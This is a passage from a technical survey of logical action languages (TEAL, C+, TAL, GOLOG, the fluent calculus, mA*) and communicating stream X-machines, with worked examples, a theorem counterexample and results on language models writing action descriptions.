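The same preference corrects the two wrong balances in the bank account. The engineer adds a third law whose condition contains both the deposit and the interest. This law sets the correct balance and overrides the other two laws.

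Writing such a law for every combination of actions would be tedious, and it is usually unnecessary. Lin and Shoham (1992), in *Concurrent Actions*, describe this difficulty as a second frame problem, concerning actions instead of fluents. If one agent paints a block blue while another closes the door, classical logic needs an "inheritance axiom" to ensure that the joint action still turns the block blue. In Thielscher's logic, all the laws in L(s) take effect together, so a joint action inherits the effects of its parts unless the engineer writes a more specific law.

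That more specific law replaces the general one completely. Hölldobler and Thielscher (1995), in *Computing change and specificity with equational logic programs*, explain this with objects and methods, as in object-oriented programming. Under the general definition of dropping, the object ends up on the floor. Fragile objects, such as a Chinese vase, have a more specific definition, under which they break. Because this definition overrides the general one, it must also include the fact that the object ends up on the floor.

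### Disputed fluents

Sometimes neither of two contradictory laws is more specific. Pushing a certain door opens it and pulling it closes it:

- (D1) {push door} : ⟨∅, {open}, ∅⟩
- (D2) {pull door} : ⟨{open}, ∅, ∅⟩

If one agent pushes the closed door, another pulls it, and a third lifts the left side of the table, then "open" is a disputed fluent, meaning that one law in L(s) adds it and another removes it. Trans alone would leave the door open, but only because it adds fluents after removing them.

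In many formal theories of the time, such a situation was impossible, so nothing followed about the next state, not even about the water. Bornscheuer and Thielscher consider this excessive. They imagine asking two passers-by for the way to the station. Both tell you to turn right, but one says the walk takes five minutes and the other says ten. A sensible person turns right and remains unsure about the time. Likewise, if two people are struggling over a door in China, we should still be able to conclude that a light goes out when somebody switches it off in Germany.

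The disagreement is about what the name of an action means. If "open the door" means doing something that results in an open door, nobody can open and close the same door at once, and it is right to call the situation impossible. Bornscheuer and Thielscher take action names to stand for concrete attempts, which can always occur together and may fail. Their reading seems better for an agent in an environment it does not control, because an agent that decides to push the door cannot decide whether anyone else pulls it.

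The logic therefore allows a state to have several possible successors. It computes Trans as before, then forms each possible successor by removing a different subset of the disputed fluents. The example has two possible successors, one with the door open and one with it closed. The water spills in both, so the logic entails that it spills.

Engineers can also describe uncertainty deliberately, by giving one law several alternative effects. Spinning the gun's cylinder, for instance, leaves the gun either loaded or unloaded. If somebody loads, spins and shoots, and the turkey is still alive after a bullet would have hit it, we can conclude that the spin unloaded the gun.

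Bornscheuer and Thielscher acknowledge that their semantics does not distinguish uncertainty the designer intended from contradictions the designer overlooked. This is a drawback for verification, because a mistake in the rules can pass for an unpredictable environment. It is therefore worth listing the disputed fluents separately and checking whether anyone intended the uncertainty in each.

### When direct execution and the logic agree

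We can work out what a TEAL specification does either by having an interpreter execute the rules directly on the temporal database or by translating the rules into causal laws and computing the developments. An engineer who proves a property of the developments and then runs the interpreter needs the two methods to agree.

Theorem 8.4 in the 1999 article states when direct execution and the translated rules agree. Suppose that, for a given set of action rules, initial state and sequence of sets of actions, direct execution can fill in the table in exactly one way. Then the translated rules have exactly one development from that initial state with those actions, with all flags false at the start. The table and the development agree on every fluent in the original specification at every time. Gabbay and colleagues add the condition that no conflict arises during execution.

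How much does "no conflict" have to cover? Consider first the clash on the shared computer in which both users take resource 1 at once. T1 and T3 become these laws:

- {r1 is free, exec(u1 takes r1)} : ⟨∅, {u1 has r1}, ∅⟩
- {r1 is free, exec(u2 takes r1)} : ⟨∅, {u2 has r1}, ∅⟩

Neither is more specific than the other, and neither removes anything. No fluent is disputed, so the treatment used for the door does not help here. Trans returns a single state, in which both users have resource 1.

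The article's translation covers the fluents and the rules but not the constraints. Without the constraints, the theorem holds but gives little assurance, because the resource has two holders in both the table and the development. If we add the constraint that access is exclusive, the successor state is inconsistent, so Φ has no value there and no development exists. Executing the two rules directly still fills in the table. If the interpreter enforces the constraint by letting one user go first, it produces an acceptable run that corresponds to no development.

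Lin and Shoham had already described this kind of clash. They use separate fluents for "opened" and "closed", which contradict each other only because a constraint forbids both at once. In their approach, the engineer resolves the clash by adding an explicit axiom, for example that closing prevails or that the two actions cancel each other.

In Thielscher's logic, the engineer can make the conflict visible by stating in each rule for taking a resource that the other parties do not have it afterwards. If both users now take resource 1, both "u1 has r1" and "u2 has r1" are disputed. That gives four candidates for the next state: both users have the resource, only user 1 has it, only user 2 has it, or neither does. Discarding those that violate a constraint removes the first and leaves three reasonable outcomes.

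The other difficulty arises without any constraint. A doorbell has two rules:

- exec(press) → X(bell sounds)
- dark ∧ exec(press) → X(porch light on)

Pressing the button in the dark gives a counterexample to the theorem as stated. In direct execution, both rules are eligible, their effects do not contradict each other, and the table has exactly one solution, in which the bell sounds and the light comes on. The corresponding causal laws have the conditions {exec(press)} and {dark, exec(press)}. The second law is more specific, so it overrides the first, and in the development the light comes on but the bell does not sound.

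The gap is in the second case of the proof, which goes from "the law is applicable" to "the effect occurs". By the definition of L(s), an applicable law takes effect only if no more specific law is applicable too. (The third case also needs a small correction. It has every unaffected fluent keep its value, which is true only of inert ones.)

An engineer could avoid the problem with the doorbell by repeating "bell sounds" in the second rule. This does not work for flags, because each flag belongs to a single rule. For example, the car park might also have a rule that if the machine is reading a card and the attendant presses a date stamp, the date is printed in the next step. The condition of its causal law contains "card read" and the attendant's action, so the law is more specific than P1. If the attendant presses the stamp while the machine is reading a card, the flag f₋₁ does not appear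 and the driver's barrier stays shut.

For the theorem to hold, then, three things must be true at every step of the execution:

1. Every constraint holds in the resulting state.
2. No fluent is disputed.
3. Every applicable law takes effect, or the laws that do take effect include all the effects of those they override.

The third condition is the one missing from the article. It in effect requires that the preference for specific laws make no difference. This is a real restriction, because the preference sometimes gives the right answer where direct execution gives the wrong one. For example, when somebody lifts both sides of the table, an interpreter that runs every eligible rule wrongly gives the result that the water spills.

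As causal laws stand, a milder preference would satisfy only one of the two examples. In an earlier action language by Baral and Gelfond, which Bornscheuer and Thielscher describe, a more specific description overrules only the effects that it contradicts. For example, pressing an electric door opener wakes the dog beside the door. Pressing it while running into the door opens the door and still wakes the dog, although the description of the joint action doesn't mention the dog. This preference would give the right result for the bell and the flag. It would give the wrong result for the table, because L3 has no effects and therefore contradicts nothing, and a causal law cannot state that a transient fluent such as "water spills" will be false. The milder preference would therefore require adding a fourth set of effects to causal laws. It would be simpler to apply the existing preference only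 to laws that the engineer marks as exceptions, and to use the same marks in the interpreter.

The rules of the shared computer satisfy the third condition. Each of their causal laws has a different action in its condition, so none is more specific than another.

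## Choosing among action languages

TEAL handles simultaneous actions and delayed effects, but it appears to have no public interpreter, so an engineer starting a project now will probably want another language. C+ and its successor BC+ are a good default, because working software exists and researchers still use it. Linköping University's Temporal Action Logics (TAL) are better for tasks with durations and clock times. GOLOG suits engineers who already know roughly what the agent should do, and mA* is for tasks that depend on what agents know about each other.

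### One delayed effect in three languages

Suppose that pressing the button at a pedestrian crossing turns the light green three steps later. In TEAL this takes one rule:

exec(press) → XXX(green)

Gelfond and Lifschitz's language A, from 1993, is the simplest of the alternatives. Its rules have the form "action causes fluent if condition", and any fluent that no rule changes keeps its value. A has no transient fluents, only one action can happen at a time, and time advances only when an action happens. We therefore need a "wait" action and two extra fluents, p1 and p2, which become true one and two steps after the press:

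- press causes p1
- wait causes ¬p1
- wait causes p2 if p1
- wait causes ¬p2 if ¬p1
- wait causes green if p2

We also have to repeat the last three rules with "press" in place of "wait", or a second press would stop the countdown. Any further action in the model needs its own copy of all four "wait" rules. These rules describe the traffic light, but A can attach them only to an agent's actions, so A is a poor choice for an environment that changes by itself.

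C+, which Giunchiglia, Lee, Lifschitz, McCain and Turner published in 2004, starts from the principle that every true fact needs a cause. Inertia is something the engineer declares for each fluent. If an inertial fluent was true and is still true, that counts as a cause. The crossing becomes:

- inertial green
- default ¬p1
- default ¬p2
- exogenous press
- press causes p1
- caused p2 after p1
- caused green after p2

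The two default declarations make p1 and p2 false unless a rule makes them true, so p1 and p2 behave like TEAL's transient fluents. "Exogenous" means the description does not specify whether anybody presses the button. The last two rules contain no action, so they apply at every step, whatever the agents do.

A fluent can be exogenous too, which is useful in an open environment. If we declare "os has r2" exogenous on the shared computer, anything we prove holds no matter how the operating system takes and returns that resource, but we can prove less.

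In TAL the crossing needs two lines:

- ∀t Per(t, green)
- [t₁, t₂] press ⇝ R([t₁ + 3] green)

The first makes "green" persistent, TAL's word for inert. Under the second, if somebody presses the button between t₁ and t₂, "green" becomes true at t₁ + 3. For a delay of 300 steps, we would only change the 3 to 300. C+ would need 299 flags or a countdown fluent, and a single countdown can track only one press.

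Doherty and Kvarnström (2008) explain in *Temporal Action Logics* how TAL solves the frame problem. A fluent is "occluded" at a time if something allows it to change then, as R does above. TAL finds the smallest set of occlusions that the rules require, then discards every history in which a persistent fluent changes without being occluded. In the Yale shooting problem, waiting occludes nothing, so the gun stays loaded.

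Besides persistent fluents, TAL has durational fluents, which return to a default value, and dynamic fluents, which vary freely. Noise, for example, is a durational fluent. If each noisy action instead turned the noise on at its start and off at its end, then when two such actions overlapped, the first to finish would turn the noise off while the other was still running. Dynamic fluents can represent parts of the environment we want to assume nothing about.

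TAL's explicit times also suit robots. *Temporal Composite Actions with Constraints* (Doherty, Kvarnström and Szałas, 2012) extends TAL with sequences, loops and parallel tasks for emergency missions, such as scanning one area for radiation and then searching another for injured people before a deadline. *Temporal Agent Programs* (Dix, Kraus and Subrahmanian, 2000) offers another way to describe long actions, for agents built on existing software. The designer sets checkpoints at which the agent's state changes during an action, so a helicopter's recorded location might change every 30 seconds of a flight.

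(The initials are a trap. Li, Hayes and Truszczyński (2012) also use "TAL", for a Temporal Action Language in which analysts write down requirements to check whether they are consistent.)

### Indirect effects and simultaneous actions

In Doherty and Kvarnström's main example, three people at an airport try to board a plane. Boris has a comb and a gun in his pocket, Dimiter is drunk, and Erik is sober and has only a comb. Without indirect effects, the rule for flying has to state that the plane, its passengers and the contents of their pockets all move. In TAL, the rule has to mention only the plane, because two dependency constraints, which are rules that apply without any action, cover the rest. When a plane arrives somewhere, so do the people on board, and when a person arrives somewhere, so does whatever is in that person's pockets.

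An ordinary constraint such as "passengers are always where their plane is" has no direction, so in some formalisms moving one passenger would also move the plane and everyone else on it. C+ also has directed rules. *LLM+AL* (Ishay and Lee, 2025) gives an example in which any action that moves a monkey holding a banana also moves the banana.

The same dependency constraints can prevent an action or make its success uncertain. Boarding a plane is possible by default, but carrying a gun in one's pocket makes it impossible, and being drunk occludes the default, so boarding may or may not be possible. Erik therefore flies, Boris doesn't because he has a gun, and Dimiter, who is drunk, may or may not fly. An engineer can add further exceptions, such as one for armed security staff, without rewriting the boarding rule.

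Simultaneous actions are harder to describe correctly. Suppose Bill lights a piece of dry wood from time 2 to time 7 while Bob pours water on it from time 3 to time 5. If the lighting rule checks only that the wood is dry at the start, the wood is burning at time 7 despite the water. If Bob keeps pouring until time 7, the lighting and pouring rules contradict each other and the whole description is inconsistent. Doherty and Kvarnström report a solution in which actions produce "influences" and separate rules define what the influences do to each fluent. The wood then catches fire only if the influence towards burning acts for three steps without a contrary influence. This avoids writing a special rule for every combination of actions, which can become unmanageable when actions overlap in many ways.

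C+ handles quantities more simply, with additive fluents. If one rule increments the bank balance by 250 and another increments it by 10, both together increment it by 260. The earlier TEAL version of the account needed an extra law to get this right.

### GOLOG and the fluent calculus

In the situation calculus, a situation is the history of actions so far. The term do(a, s) stands for the situation that results from doing action a in situation s, and fluents take a situation as an argument. *Using Large Language Models for Abstraction of Planning Domains* (2025) gives the example of a door that is not open in the initial situation S₀ but is open in do(open(Door1), S₀).

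Raymond Reiter's solution to the frame problem is to write one axiom per fluent that covers everything that can change it. For the shared computer, user 1 has resource 1 after an action if and only if

- the action was "u1 takes r1", or
- user 1 already had it, and the action was neither "u1 drops r1" nor "u1 succeeds".

Six such axioms replace the 68 frame axioms counted earlier. Another 14 state when each action is possible.

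GOLOG is a programming language on top of these axioms. *An Automatic Sound and Complete Abstraction Method for Generalized Planning* (2025) lists its constructs, which include tests, sequences, loops and free choices. A program for user 1 could be:

((take r1 ; take r2) | (take r2 ; take r1)) ; succeed

The semicolon means "then" and the bar means "choose either". The interpreter uses the axioms to find a choice that can be carried out. The engineer writes the known part of a plan and leaves the rest to search, which is usually much less work than planning from scratch.

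A situation is a history of actions, so the environment's changes have to be actions too. Gabbay and colleagues criticise GOLOG for this because it makes assumptions about the environment part of the program, whereas TEAL allows arbitrary interference and deals with it when it happens. They raise a similar objection to Allen and Ferguson's temporal logic, in which the engineer has to list all external events in advance. The objection is fair for execution, where an interpreter can read the current values from its database. It is weaker for proofs, because a TEAL development also contains only the changes somebody has described. IndiGolog, a later version of GOLOG, accepts actions by others while the program is running.

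Thielscher's fluent calculus represents a state as a collection of fluents, and each action removes some fluents and adds others, much as Trans does in TEAL's logic. It has a practical advantage for long-running agents. A standard GOLOG interpreter checks whether a condition currently holds by working back through every action since the start, which gets slower as the history grows. FLUX, the programming language based on the fluent calculus, updates the state after each action and can then discard the history. It can also work with an incomplete description of the state. Thielscher's *Action Programming Languages* (2008) is a book on languages of this kind.

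### Agents with different knowledge

The descriptions so far concern what is true, and they don't distinguish what user 1 knows from what user 2 knows. mA*, by Baral, Gelfond, Pontelli and Son, is for tasks where this distinction matters. Suppose Ann, Bob and Carl are in a room with a coin in a closed box. Ann looks inside and learns which side is up. Bob sees her look, so he learns that she knows, but not which side is up. Carl is facing the wall and still believes that nobody knows.

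In mA* the engineer states which agents observe an action fully, which observe only that it happens, and which are unaware of it. A state consists of several possible worlds and links that record which worlds each agent considers possible. Actions change fluents much as in A, so unaffected fluents keep their values. Unaware agents keep their old beliefs. Agents can act to change the world, sense something or announce something. As in A, the environment can be modelled as another agent, but nothing changes without an action.

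An engineer who needs both beliefs and clock times could look at *Planning Speech Acts* (2009), which adds beliefs and commitments to TAL so that agents can plan to inform each other or make requests.

### Complexity and software

In A, predicting the result of known actions from a fully known state is easy, because a program computes one state after another. Finding a plan of limited length is NP-complete, which means we can check a proposed plan quickly but know no method that always finds one quickly. Without a limit on length, it is PSPACE-complete, which is believed to be harder. In the part of C+ that solvers support, finding a course of events of limited length that reaches a goal is also NP-complete. Finding a plan that works whatever the environment does is generally harder.

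The situation calculus and the fluent calculus are undecidable in general, so no program can answer every question about them, and their interpreters work with restricted versions. Bolander and Andersen proved in 2011 that planning with nested beliefs, as in mA*, is also undecidable. TAL theories reduce to first-order logic, so people can use ordinary theorem provers, as Magnusson (2007) does in *Deductive Planning and Composite Actions in Temporal Action Logic*. Doherty and colleagues give a polynomial-time method for a restricted class with bounded structures.

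| Language | Simultaneous actions | Delayed effects | Indirect effects | Clock time | Differing knowledge | Software |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | no | flags, repeated for every action | no | no | no | easy to encode in clingo |
| C+, BC+ | yes | flags or a counter | yes | steps only | no | Cplus2ASP, clingo |
| GOLOG | in extensions | an extra action | worked into the axioms | in extensions | in extensions | IndiGolog |
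| Fluent calculus | in extensions | extra fluents | in extensions | in extensions | one agent's knowledge | FLUX |
| TAL | yes | direct | yes | yes | in an extension | VITAL, TALplanner (old) |
| mA* | no | no | no | no | yes | EFP, a research planner |
| TEAL | yes | direct | only in a later step | steps only | no | none public |

The most dependable software is clingo, a solver for answer set programming. The user writes rules and constraints, and clingo finds the sets of facts that satisfy them. Babb and Lee's *Cplus2ASP* (2013) translates C+ into answer set programs. *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with RoadLogic* (2026) uses clingo with rules in the style of A to describe driving scenarios, and *Can LLMs Generate Good Stories?* (2025) models story plots in BC+.

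TAL's tools have fared worse. Linköping University's *The TAL Project*, last updated in 2014, offers 1999 versions of its reasoning tool, says the 1997 version is no longer available, and describes a 2001 version as not ready yet. TALplanner won a prize at the 2000 planning competition.

TEAL seems to have seen little use or development after 1999. Gabbay and colleagues left its implementation to others, later work rarely cites it, and Thielscher moved to the fluent calculus. Ishay and Lee's list of action languages, which runs from A to BC+, omits it. The Gelfond and Lifschitz line of languages is still active. *Reconfigurable Action Theories* (2026), for example, draws on it for a formal foundation of agent harnesses, the software that connects a language model to its tools.

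### Action descriptions written by language models

Like genRTEC, Ishay and Lee's LLM+AL uses a language model to write rules and leaves the reasoning to a solver. Given a puzzle in English, the model first chooses fluents and actions. It then lists the relevant knowledge in English, including facts too obvious for the puzzle to mention, such as that crossing the river changes where the boat is. Next it translates each statement into BC+:

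cross(V) causes loc(V) = Loc if going(V) = Loc

Finally, the model revises the program, trying to correct any errors the solver reports. It also writes small test queries and marks each as possible or impossible. For instance, an overloaded boat crossing the river should be impossible. If the solver's result differs from the mark, the model rechecks the rules and the query.

Ishay and Lee tested LLM+AL on 30 puzzles, using OpenAI's o1-preview as the model. Seventeen were versions of the missionaries and cannibals puzzle, in which a small boat must carry everyone across a river without cannibals ever outnumbering missionaries. LLM+AL solved 15 puzzles without help, while o1-preview alone solved 12 and ChatGPT-4 solved 13 by writing Python programs. The lead is modest and the models date from 2024, so the results are weak evidence of what current models can do unaided.

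A more lasting advantage is that people can repair rules. The rules for each of the other 15 puzzles needed one to seven manual corrections, whereas 50 rounds of corrections to ChatGPT-4's direct answers did not fix them. The solver can also prove that no plan exists up to a given length, while o1-preview wrongly declared five solvable puzzles impossible.

The errors before and after the model's own revision were:

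| Error | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Missing declaration | 18 | 7 |
| Syntax error in a declaration | 11 | 1 |
| Declaration with the wrong meaning | 3 | 4 |
| Missing rule | 16 | 12 |
| Rule for something the puzzle doesn't say | 5 | 5 |
| Rule that gets the puzzle wrong | 10 | 8 |
| Error in the query | 7 | 5 |
| Total | 70 | 42 |

Revision removed most of the errors that a solver reports, but few of the others. In one puzzle, only one missionary and one cannibal can row, and the model added a rule that the two rowers may not share the boat. Such a rule is worse in verification than in a puzzle because it excludes behaviour that can happen. A model checker may then report that a system is safe because the description omits the dangerous case.

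Recent results fit this pattern. *Distilling Answer Set Programming Theories from Large Language Models* (2026) reports that all of the frontier models' theories parsed, but 12 of 19 samples from one small model did not. Theories that run can still give a wrong answer or none. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) reports a similar gap for PDDL, the standard language for planning problems. On the Planetarium benchmark, over 96% of translations were syntactically correct, but only 24.8% to 34.2% had the right meaning.

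Language models do better on narrower tasks. Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, had six models translate video game testers' goals, and each model got more than 92% right. A goal specifies what should be true at the end, so the model doesn't have to work out what every action changes. *ProRAC* (2025) finds that when models work out these changes in prose, they make some errors that correspond to the frame problem and others where they overlook indirect effects.

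*Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026) has a planner run the description, which catches descriptions that don't work at all. Checking the description against known plans is a stronger test. *Model Space Reasoning as Search in Feedback Space for Planning Domain Generation* (2026) uses such plans as feedback for the model that writes the description. If the rules rule out a plan that works in reality, the engineer can look for a rule that is too strict or an effect that is missing.

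## Modelling one agent or several as X-machines

An action description can specify what happens when user 1 takes a resource, but it usually doesn't specify when user 1 will try to take it. An X-machine models the agent itself, specifying how it responds to each input. In *From Formal Modelling to Agent Simulation Execution and Testing*, Sakellariou, Dranidis and colleagues match the parts of the machine to the parts of an agent. The inputs are what the agent perceives, the memory holds its beliefs, and the outputs are its actions. A state can also represent the agent's current goal.

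### From Eilenberg to the stream X-machine

Eilenberg's X-machine (1974) is a finite state machine in which each arrow is labelled with an operation on a set X. X can contain anything, such as numbers, databases or the contents of a screen. To run the machine, we convert the input into an element of X, follow a path from an initial state to a final one, applying each arrow's operation in turn, and convert the result into an output. X-machines can describe any computation. Laycock (1993), in *The Theory and Practice of Specification Based Software Testing*, regrets that Eilenberg never fully described the model's potential.

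Few people used the model until 1988, when Holcombe proposed it for specification. It appealed because an engineer could draw a system's control as a diagram and describe its data separately, in the operations. Holcombe's workshop notes, *X-machines* (1988), list applications that include a shift register, a communications protocol and a user interface.

The original model suits interactive systems badly because it takes all its input at the start and produces its output at the end. Laycock's example is a machine that reads a name of up to n letters. One way to model the typing is to give every key its own function. Each letter then needs three versions (for when there is room for more letters, when this is the last one that fits, and when there is no room left), which makes 79 functions with the Return key. A mouse would need a function for every position on the screen.

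Laycock solved this with a form of X that Eilenberg had already suggested, made up of an input stream, a memory and an output stream. Each function takes the next symbol from the input, may change the memory, and adds one symbol to the output. It cannot read later inputs or earlier outputs. Laycock called this a stream X-machine. Four functions are now enough to read the name: one adds a letter, one adds the last letter that fits, one responds to Return, and one ignores any further letters. Because every input produces an output, a tester can observe the machine at each step.

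### The definition

A stream X-machine is an 8-tuple (Σ, Γ, Q, M, Φ, F, q₀, m₀), where

- Σ and Γ are the finite sets of inputs and outputs
- Q is the finite set of states, here called control states
- M is the set of possible memory values, which may be infinite
- Φ is a finite set of processing functions φ: Σ × M → Γ × M
- F: Q × Φ → Q gives the next control state
- q₀ and m₀ are the initial control state and the initial memory.

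The processing functions are partial, so each is defined only for some pairs of input and memory. The condition that selects those pairs is the function's guard. Suppose the machine is in state q with memory m and receives the input σ. It can apply any function φ on an arrow leaving q whose guard holds for σ and m. If φ(σ, m) = (γ, m′), applying φ makes the machine output γ, change its memory to m′ and move to state F(q, φ).

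In a deterministic machine, at most one function can apply at a time. Bălănescu, Cowling and colleagues (1999), in *Communicating Stream X-Machines Systems are no more than X-Machines*, state three requirements for this. There is one initial state, a function leads from a given state to only one next state, and any two different functions φ₁ and φ₂ that leave the same state have disjoint domains:

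dom φ₁ ∩ dom φ₂ = ∅

Laycock calls a machine "deterministic" without the condition on domains and "fully-deterministic" with it. Eleftherakis and Kefalas call their 8-tuple deterministic, but nothing in the tuple prevents two guards from overlapping, so the engineer has to check for overlap separately. If no function applies, the machine is stuck.

### The X-ray beamer

The beamer introduced earlier has three control states (ready, charging and beaming) and three buttons. Its memory is a pair (max, c), where max is the maximum charge and c the current charge. It starts in the ready state with memory (30, 0). Each output is a message and a charge, which the machine shows on a screen.

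| Function | Button | Guard | Output | New value of c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| charge | charge | c < max | "charging", new c | c + 10, or max if that is lower |
| reject_charge | charge | c = max | "charge rejected", c | unchanged |
| reject_beam | beam | c < max | "beam rejected", c | unchanged |
| beam | beam | c = max | "beaming", 0 | 0 |
| reset | reset | none | "resetting", 0 | 0 |
| continue_beaming | charge or beam | c = 0 | "still beaming", 0 | 0 |

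Ten arrows connect the states:

- From ready, charge leads to charging, while reject_beam and reset lead back to ready.
- From charging, beam leads to beaming and reset leads to ready. The functions charge, reject_charge and reject_beam lead back to charging.
- From beaming, reset leads to ready and continue_beaming leads back to beaming.

The table corrects an error in the original, where reject_beam displays max instead of c. A nurse who pressed "beam" after a single press of "charge" would have seen 30 on the screen when the actual charge was 10. A proof that the charge never exceeds the maximum would not reveal this error, but someone watching an animation of the model might notice it.

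The beamer is deterministic, even though some of its functions accept the same input. When c is 0, both charge and continue_beaming accept the charge button, and both reject_beam and continue_beaming accept the beam button. These functions never compete because continue_beaming applies only in the beaming state, where charge and reject_beam never apply. The guards in the charging state do not overlap.

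The machine also has no function that accepts the charge or beam button when it is ready with a charge of 30, but it needs none because this combination cannot occur. The machine starts in the ready state with a charge of 0, and only reset, which sets the charge to 0, leads back to that state. Laycock calls a memory value attainable in a state if some sequence of inputs brings the machine to that state with that value, so a charge of 30 is not attainable in the ready state. Of the 12 combinations of three states with charges of 0, 10, 20 and 30, the machine can reach only five.

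Here is one run:

| Button | Function | Output | Next state | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | | ready | 0 |
| charge | charge | charging, 10 | charging | 10 |
| beam | reject_beam | beam rejected, 10 | charging | 10 |
| charge | charge | charging, 20 | charging | 20 |
| charge | charge | charging, 30 | charging | 30 |
| charge | reject_charge | charge rejected, 30 | charging | 30 |
| beam | beam | beaming, 0 | beaming | 0 |
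| charge | continue_beaming | still beaming, 0 | beaming | 0 |
| reset | reset | resetting, 0 | ready | 0 |

The same button triggers three different functions in this run, depending on the state and the charge.

An X-machine takes a step only when an input arrives, so the beam stays on until somebody presses "reset". If the beam should stop by itself after two seconds, a clock has to supply an input such as "time is up". In TEAL, by contrast, the world moves to its next state even if nobody acts.

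To let software process such models, engineers write them in the X-Machine Definition Language (XMDL), which uses ordinary keyboard characters. Variables start with a question mark. In XMDL, reject_beam and its two arrows could look like this:

```
#transition (ready, reject_beam) = ready.
#transition (charging, reject_beam) = charging.

#fun reject_beam ((beam_button), (?max, ?c)) =
  if ?c < ?max then
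  ((beam_rejected, ?c), (?max, ?c)).
```

A program called X-System checks XMDL code for errors, translates it into the programming language Prolog and animates the machine.

### Control state or memory?

Without a memory, the beamer would need five states for a maximum of 30 mV and 32 for a maximum of 300 mV. The X-machine has three states in both cases. The memory simplifies the diagram but doesn't reduce the number of situations the machine can be in, and a model checker still has to deal with all of them.

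An engineer could also go to the other extreme and use a single control state, with a memory variable for the mode. The guard of beam would become "the mode is charging and c = max". This machine would respond exactly as before, but its diagram would be one circle with six loops and would not show that charging comes before beaming. It would also weaken the tests, because the X-machine testing method assumes that the processing functions are correct and looks for errors in how the arrows connect them. If the order of the modes is in the guards instead of the arrows, the method assumes that order is correct instead of testing it.

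A sensible compromise is to use control states for differences in what the agent can do next, and memory for quantities and records.

In *Extending X-Machines to Support Representation of Spatial 2-D Agents*, Petreska, Kefalas and colleagues compare three models of a simple foraging agent that wanders at random, picks up any block it finds and carries it to a base.

The most abstract model has four control states: carrying nothing, has seen a block, carrying a block, and at the base. Its memory holds three true-or-false values for whether the agent is carrying a block, is at the base and sees a block. The memory largely repeats the control state, so few of the 32 combinations of the two make sense, and the functions have to keep them consistent. The model also omits all locations.

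A more detailed model has two control states, carrying nothing and carrying a block. Its memory contains the positions of the agent, the base and every block, and its only input is the agent's new position. The agent therefore starts with a complete map. If somebody else moves a block, the map becomes wrong, and the agent has no input that would let it detect the change.

Petreska and colleagues prefer a model with the same two control states but no map. The memory contains the agent's position, the base's position and the identity of the block the agent is carrying, if any. Each input gives the new position and the block found there. This model is also the best of the three for an environment that changes by itself, because the agent learns about blocks only when it reaches them. However, it depends on the sensors reporting blocks correctly.

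### Connecting several machines

Eleftherakis and colleagues build larger systems from X-machine types. A type is an X-machine without an initial state or an initial memory, and an engineer can turn one type into several agents by supplying these. A communicating X-machine system is then a pair

Z = ((Cᵢ)ᵢ₌₁,…,ₙ, CR)

The Cᵢ are the agents. CR is a set of ordered pairs of agents, and (Cᵢ, Cₖ) is in CR if agent i can send messages to an input stream of agent k. A processing function now has the form

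φ((σ)ⱼ, m) = ((γ)ₖ, m′)

The function reads σ from agent j and sends γ to agent k. If j or k is the agent's own number, the function uses the agent's ordinary input or output stream, respectively.

Their example is a robot that takes items from an input buffer, processes them one at a time and puts them in an output buffer. Both buffers belong to the same type. A buffer is empty, non-empty or full, and its memory holds a set of items and a capacity. The robot is ready, processing, finished with an item, or blocked. In XMDL-c, the version of XMDL for communicating machines, an engineer could create the input buffer, with room for five items, like this:

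```
#model input_store instance_of buffer with:
  #init_state {empty};
  #init_memory (nil, 5).
```

A second declaration, in the robot's own description, connects its function start to that buffer:

```
#communication of function start:
  #reads from input_store.
```

Suppose the input buffer is empty, the robot is ready and the output buffer is full. Item 1, of type A, then passes through the system as follows:

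1. The item arrives at the input buffer. The function add_item stores it, and the buffer becomes non-empty.
2. The buffer receives a request to release the item. Since this is the only item, the function become_empty applies, takes it out and sends it to the robot.
3. The robot's function start reads the item and stores it in the robot's memory. The robot is now processing.
4. The robot receives the input "process finished", and end_process moves it to the finished state.
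5. The robot receives a message that the output buffer is full, and block makes it wait with the item.
6. When a place becomes free, another message triggers unblock, and the item can go to the output buffer. It takes the last free place, so that buffer stores it with become_full.

Processing takes time, but the robot cannot measure it, so the end of the process has to arrive as an input, as with the beamer.

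The guard on add_item requires the number of items plus one to be at most the capacity (≤) in the mathematical definition, but less than the capacity (<) in the XMDL code. Suppose a buffer with capacity 5 holds four items. With ≤, both add_item and become_full can accept the fifth item, so the machine is not deterministic. If add_item accepts it, the buffer holds five items but remains in the non-empty state. No function then accepts a sixth item, because ignore_add, which discards surplus items, applies only in the full state.

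With <, only become_full can accept the fifth item, so the code is right. The code does require a capacity of at least two, because an empty buffer can accept an item only through add_item, and the guard of add_item is never true if the capacity is one.

A set has no order, so the buffer alone cannot release items in the order they arrived. Eleftherakis and colleagues add a controller, another X-machine, which records the order and selects the item for the buffer to release. To process the newest item first, an engineer would replace the controller and keep the buffer type. However, the system then contains two records of what is in the buffer, and the messages between the machines must keep them consistent.

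### One large machine instead of several small ones

Bălănescu and colleagues proved that for every communicating stream X-machine system there is a single stream X-machine that produces the same outputs from the same inputs. In their version, the machines communicate through a grid of mailboxes. Mailbox Cᵢⱼ holds at most one message from machine i to machine j. The sender waits while the mailbox is full, and the receiver waits while it is empty. A machine that is not communicating does not wait. If it has no applicable function, it blocks, and so does the whole system.

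The example produces sequences such as aabb and abab, which have equal numbers of a's and b's and in which, reading from left to right, the b's never outnumber the a's. Machine 1 sends machine 3 requests to write a's and occasionally sends machine 2 the number it has requested. Machine 2 then sends machine 3 requests for that many b's. Machine 1 waits until machine 3 has collected the last request for an a before sending machine 2 a number. Without this wait, machine 3 might collect a request for a b first and write the letters in the wrong order.

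The single machine has one state for each combination of the components' control states. Its memory contains all the components' memories and all the mailboxes. In each of its functions, every component either runs one of its own functions or does nothing, and no two components use the same mailbox at once.

By the theorem, connecting X-machines adds no computing power. The single machine can be much harder to analyse, however, because n components with s states each give it up to sⁿ states. The two buffers and the robot have 3 × 4 × 3 = 36 combinations of states, which is manageable, but ten such robots have 4¹⁰, or just over a million. Each robot has six functions and can also do nothing, so the single machine for ten robots has up to 7¹⁰ − 1 combined functions, about 282 million. Bălănescu and colleagues' upper limit on the number of test sequences for ten robots is about 3 × 10²⁰, even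 if the program has no more states than the model.

A system can also fail when each of its parts is correct. On the shared computer, each user can follow a reasonable X-machine that takes one resource, takes the other and then finishes. The livelock appears only when the machines are combined and each user holds one resource, so checking the users one at a time would miss it.

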